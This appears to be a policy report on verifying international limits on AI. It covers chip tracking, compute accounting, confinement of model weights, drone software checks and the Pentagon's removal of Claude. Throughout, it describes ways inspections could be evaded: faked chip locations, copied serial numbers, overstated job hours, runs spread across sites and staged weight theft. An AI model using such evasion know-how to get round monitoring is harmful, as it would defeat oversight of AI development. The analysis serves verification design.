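Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. A hidden data centre may be hard to find, and several small ones can work together as a large one, but the supply chain for chips is narrow enough to monitor. Inspectors could register each new chip as it leaves the factory. For chips already in use, owners would declare how many they have and where. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave.

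This needs no new technology, but a factory register that began now would not include chips already shipped, so counting those depends on another baseline declaration. According to the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia, the American company whose chips dominate the market, disclosed that it had shipped four million Hopper chips and three million newer Blackwell chips by October 2025.

Inspectors might also check a chip's location remotely. The chip would hold a secret key and use it to sign replies to a nearby server. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within one millisecond must be within 100 km of it. The chip could be in Johor, across the border in Malaysia, but not in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away, because the signal would need at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who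 extracted the key could fake the location.

Serial numbers make weak tags because anyone can copy them, and smugglers have already beaten simpler checks this way. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told Congress that some smugglers had prepared for inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses the gap in estimating how many chips smugglers have taken to China in breach of American export controls:

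136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

That is an inventory difference of 37 per cent. American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, but nobody has proved that the missing chips went there. The low end of Epoch AI's range for Megaspeed is zero. Chips in transit or at a site that Nvidia had not catalogued would produce the same difference.

Nvidia had put little effort into tracking its products. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* reported that about three dozen of its 42,000 employees work on trade compliance. Shipping records show that equipment worth more than $800 million reached Megaspeed after Nvidia had blacklisted the firm. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed that people were smuggling computers containing its chips. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal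 exposes Chinese access to US chips* reported that he blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells to computer makers and they sell to data centres.

Nvidia says it will require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). But a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. Until recently, a customer in Shenzhen could legally rent chips in Johor over the internet. Grunewald estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that smuggled and remotely rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power. In mid-November the US government began requiring overseas data centres that serve customers in certain countries to identify the end users.

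### What a 1 per cent error would leave

Suppose a future agreement covers 10 million chips and the records are wrong by 1 per cent:

10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000 chips

The example is hypothetical, but its total is realistic given Nvidia's sales, and an error of 1 per cent would be a good result. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its estimate of the world's stock, which had been too high by the equivalent of about a million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, or around 5 per cent of the total. Epoch had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category for other owners. Inspectors with access to factory records should do better than outsiders who work from sales figures.

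The missing 100,000 chips could be enough to train a leading model, which takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips by Barnett's figures. According to The Straits Times, DeepSeek developed one of its models with only thousands of smuggled chips.

How 100,000 missing chips would compare with a large AI company's computing power depends on the type of chip. IFP estimates that two million H200s, an older Nvidia chip, roughly matched OpenAI's computing power in early 2026, so 100,000 H200s would be about a twentieth of that. Most of Megaspeed's missing chips were newer, and Epoch AI counts the 50,000 as equivalent to 111,000 H100s. At that rate, 100,000 would equal 222,000 H100s, about a third of what Elon Musk's company xAI had at the end of 2025.

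Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The compressed weights of K3.1 Pro fit on eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, so 100,000 such chips could run:

100,000 / 8 = 12,500 copies at once

A state that cheated couldn't count on hiding all 100,000 chips. If the 1 per cent marks the edge of a 95 per cent range, the National Academies' rule for nuclear material suggests that the state could be confident of hiding about 20,000 of them. That would still be twice the lower of Barnett's two figures.

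### Accounting for computing time

After locating the chips, inspectors need to find out what they are being used for. In compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of its jobs and shows that it had too little chip time left for a banned one. The unit is the chip-hour, which is one chip working for one hour.

Suppose an agreement bans any training run larger than 20 million chip-hours, roughly 10,000 chips working for 12 weeks. Over the same 12 weeks, a data centre with 100,000 chips has:

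100,000 × 24 × 84 = 201.6 million chip-hours

If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 95 per cent of the data centre's 200 million chip-hours, about 10 million are unaccounted for, which is too few for a banned run. If they can confirm only 85 per cent, about 30 million are unaccounted for, and the operator could have used them for a hidden banned run.

Inspectors could confirm a declared training run by repeating parts of it. They can pick stretches between the saved intermediate versions at random, redo the calculation and see whether it produces the next version. If the developer has invented 5 per cent of the stretches, 60 checks have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. For a run with 1,000 stretches, that means repeating 6 per cent of the work.

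For this, the inspectors would need a computer that both sides trust, since it would handle the developer's secrets. Scher and Thiergart call that requirement "a tall order". Baker and colleagues add that nobody yet has a reliable way to detect code and data that a developer has designed to pass the re-run.

A developer can also exaggerate how long honest work took, much as a state can hide plutonium by exaggerating its losses. Suppose a job runs the chips at 40 per cent of their top speed, but the developer reports 30 per cent. It then declares a third more hours than the job used, which leaves a quarter of the declared hours free for something else. Repeating the calculation wouldn't expose this, because the results are genuine. Inspectors would need to know how fast the job should run, which Baker and colleagues also list as a research problem.

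*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in 2025, requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't determine. Inspectors then keep checking that the chips stay off. This is much easier to verify, just as confirming that a bunker is empty is easier than measuring a warhead, but the owner loses every harmless use of the chips.

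### What inspectors could use today

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Three rely on equipment, and three rely on people. The table adds on-site counting, which Scher and Thiergart think could begin immediately:

| Method | Ready now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Yes, with access | Misses undeclared chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Largely | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
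| Interviews with staff | Largely | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Yes | Other countries can't easily check the findings |
| Security features inside chips | In part | Inspectors may not trust the supplier, and owners may have to replace older chips |
| Devices that read the traffic between chips | No | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power sensors combined with re-running | No | Needs trusted computers and better ways to catch faked work |

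A determined state could probably get around the three equipment layers until researchers have made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one device in less than two years. It would be a secure processor attached to an existing AI chip, and it could compare the chip's memory with the declared job. Its case would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), by researchers from China and several Western institutions, still concluded that practical arrangements would require more research and testing.

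Whistleblowers may therefore matter most at first. Baker and colleagues favour private reporting on a narrow list of violations, so that an employee can alert inspectors without publishing the company's secrets. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes to work well, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective they would be.

The speed of AI development is one reason for caution. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a weapons programme, that each person who knows a secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in any year. If 300 people know about a training run that lasts three months, the chance that one of them reveals it before it finishes is:

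1 − 0.999^(300 × 0.25) = 7 per cent

Over ten years, there would be a 95 per cent chance of at least one of the same 300 people coming forward. Someone might still come forward after the training run ended, but by then the weights would exist.

### When fewer chips are enough

Better training methods make any limit on chips weaker over time. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips today. At the slowest rate Barnett cites, the number falls by a factor of three each year:

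| Years from now | Chips needed for the same ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 3,700 |

At the fastest rate, a factor of 60, the number of chips needed would fall to about 1,700 in one year. Even at the slow rate, by the third year an agreement that covered only sites with more than 10,000 chips would miss this training run. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit and visiting more sites. *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 survey of these methods, leaves open whether someone could break an agreement with consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors, which matters more as the limit falls.

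How useful chip accounting is depends on what the agreement is for. It could slow a race to build the most advanced models for some time, because those models will probably continue to need the most chips. But it can't keep a particular ability out of reach for long.

A state could also spread a training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart think data centres with as few as 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, and 20 of them would have 100,000 chips. Unconfirmed chip-hours also add up across sites. If a country has 20 data centres like the one above, each with 10 million unconfirmed chip-hours, every site would pass inspection on its own, but together they would have 200 million, enough for ten banned runs.

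Scher and Thiergart's most promising proposal is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. Groups of 128 chips would have fast links inside the group and a very slow link to everything else. The slow links would hinder training a model across groups, which requires exchanging huge amounts of data, but not answering questions, which only requires sending out text. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see anyone's code. But engineers keep finding ways to train over slower links, so the speed limit might have to be lowered over time.

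### Keeping the weights in one building

None of these checks would stop someone from running one secret copy of a model on eight chips. To prevent that copy from existing, inspectors would have to keep the model's weights in one secure, closely monitored data centre from the start, as Scher and Thiergart suggest.

Confining a model is easier than recalling it because inspectors have to guard one perimeter instead of finding an unknown number of copies. But confinement has to begin before training ends, and it doesn't help with a model whose weights are already public.

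A slow outgoing connection would help here as well. The compressed weights of K3.1 Pro come to 11.2 trillion bits, which take 19 minutes to send at 10 billion bits a second. If inspectors capped the data centre's outgoing traffic at one million bits a second, sending the file would take:

11.2 trillion / 1 million = 11.2 million seconds, or about 130 days

The capped link could still carry around 20,000 words of text a second. A service with millions of users would need a faster link, and at 100 million bits a second someone could send out the whole file in 31 hours. Inspectors would then have to check the content of outgoing data as well as its speed, and search people at the door for portable drives.

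Theft is the main threat to this arrangement, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Stolen plutonium might at least leave a gap in the inventory records, but after a theft of model weights, inspectors could visit the data centre every day and find everything in order.

The assurance therefore weakens with time even if nothing seems to go wrong. If the chance of an unnoticed theft is 5 per cent a year, the chance that the weights are still confined after five years is:

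0.95^5 = 77 per cent

A government that wanted to keep a copy of the weights outside the perimeter could also let a friendly hacker take one and then report it stolen. Scher and Thiergart list protecting weights from theft among the work that has to start early, and they doubt that the security features of existing AI chips would withstand a well-resourced state.

### Weapons whose abilities are in the software

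Chip accounting is of little use for a weapon that needs only one chip. A drone with a camera, a processor and an explosive charge could run software that waits for an operator to approve each target, or a version that picks targets itself. If a state announced that it had withdrawn the second version, its drones would look exactly the same as before.

An update could restore the ability on every drone at once within minutes, whereas reversing the B-1B bomber conversion would require physical work on each aircraft.

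Even the possibility of a software update can worry a government. In September 2026 a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, a supply chain risk. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. An arms inspector would have the same worry about a drone's owner, because testing the drone's current software gives little evidence of what it will run later.

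Inspectors could check the hardware instead. If a drone has no processor able to recognise targets, a software update cannot add that ability. The lack of such a processor would be good evidence, but a drone that uses a camera to navigate or avoid obstacles may need the same parts. Inspectors could also record a hash of the approved software and check it on later visits. They would have to rely on the drone to report its own software accurately, and the owner could change the software between visits.

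Each drone could also log its targets and the operator's approvals in a chain of sealed entries, like the proposed passports for warheads. The log would help in investigating a particular strike, but it would show only how the owner had used the drone, not what the drone could do. An owner preparing to break the agreement could install software that kept no log.

A promise of human control is even harder to check. After a summit in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

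Even an accurate log of human approvals could prove only that an officer pressed a button, not that the officer considered the decision. In March a retired American admiral, Mark Montgomery, said the US military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day in the war on Iran, with a human still in the loop. If ten officers each spent an eight-hour shift reviewing those targets, they would have less than five minutes for each one.

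### Taking Claude out of the Pentagon

In 2026 the US military had to remove Claude, an AI model it was using in a war. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that the law already prohibited those uses.

On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set a six-month deadline for ending the use of Anthropic's products. In a memo on 6 March, the department's chief information officer gave commanders 180 days to remove the products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors had to stop using them on Pentagon work. Only the chief information officer could grant exemptions, and only for critical work with no alternative, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove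 Anthropic AI technology*.

The 180 days ran out on 2 September. Eight days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90 per cent of the move was complete. He added that all the work on Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". But MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a republished BBC report, cites several people familiar with the matter who said that the military had still been using Claude the week before and that it was embedded in Maven. Michael and these sources disagree about Maven, and outsiders can't tell who is right. The Pentagon gave MeriTalk the same one-line confirmation,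 with no inventory or outside check (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

A later report shows how a removed model could come back without anyone ordering it. WIRED alleged that an Accenture contractor connected a personal Claude agent to an unclassified Pentagon network for about two months. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. The article doesn't say when the agent was running, so it's unclear whether the alleged connection came after the deadline.

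The Pentagon's withdrawal of Claude should have been easy to confirm, because the Pentagon wanted Claude gone, controlled its own networks and could punish contractors who disobeyed. An inspector could have compared the Pentagon's statement with network logs and any usage records that Anthropic held.

The Pentagon also withdrew a product, Claude, but moved the work to models from other companies, including OpenAI and xAI, so Maven kept the ability to use AI to help find targets. Anthropic still has Claude, and the Pentagon could start using it again if the two sides settled their dispute.

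### If a government refuses access

The methods that are ready now tend to need the most access. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because inspectors who can walk into a data centre can often do without technology that doesn't exist yet. But they assume that governments strongly want an agreement, and *How to Catch a GPU* sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections.

Baker and colleagues note that other states could treat a refusal as a sign of cheating, though Iran's case shows that this inference can be unreliable. Data centres are large and mostly civilian, so, like enrichment plants, they should be easier to open to inspectors than military bases. A data centre that runs military AI would be harder to open.

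The United States and China have made little practical progress. In September 2026 their negotiators discussed an emergency channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but by mid-November it was not yet working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Such a channel would be far less intrusive than letting inspectors count chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 feasibility study, points out that the nuclear inspection system took decades to build and still has significant gaps, while AI is advancing much faster.

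American export controls also make it harder for China to declare all its chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. A complete declaration would include the smuggled chips, and their serial numbers could lead American investigators to the people who supplied them. If China left them out, its declaration would be false from the start.
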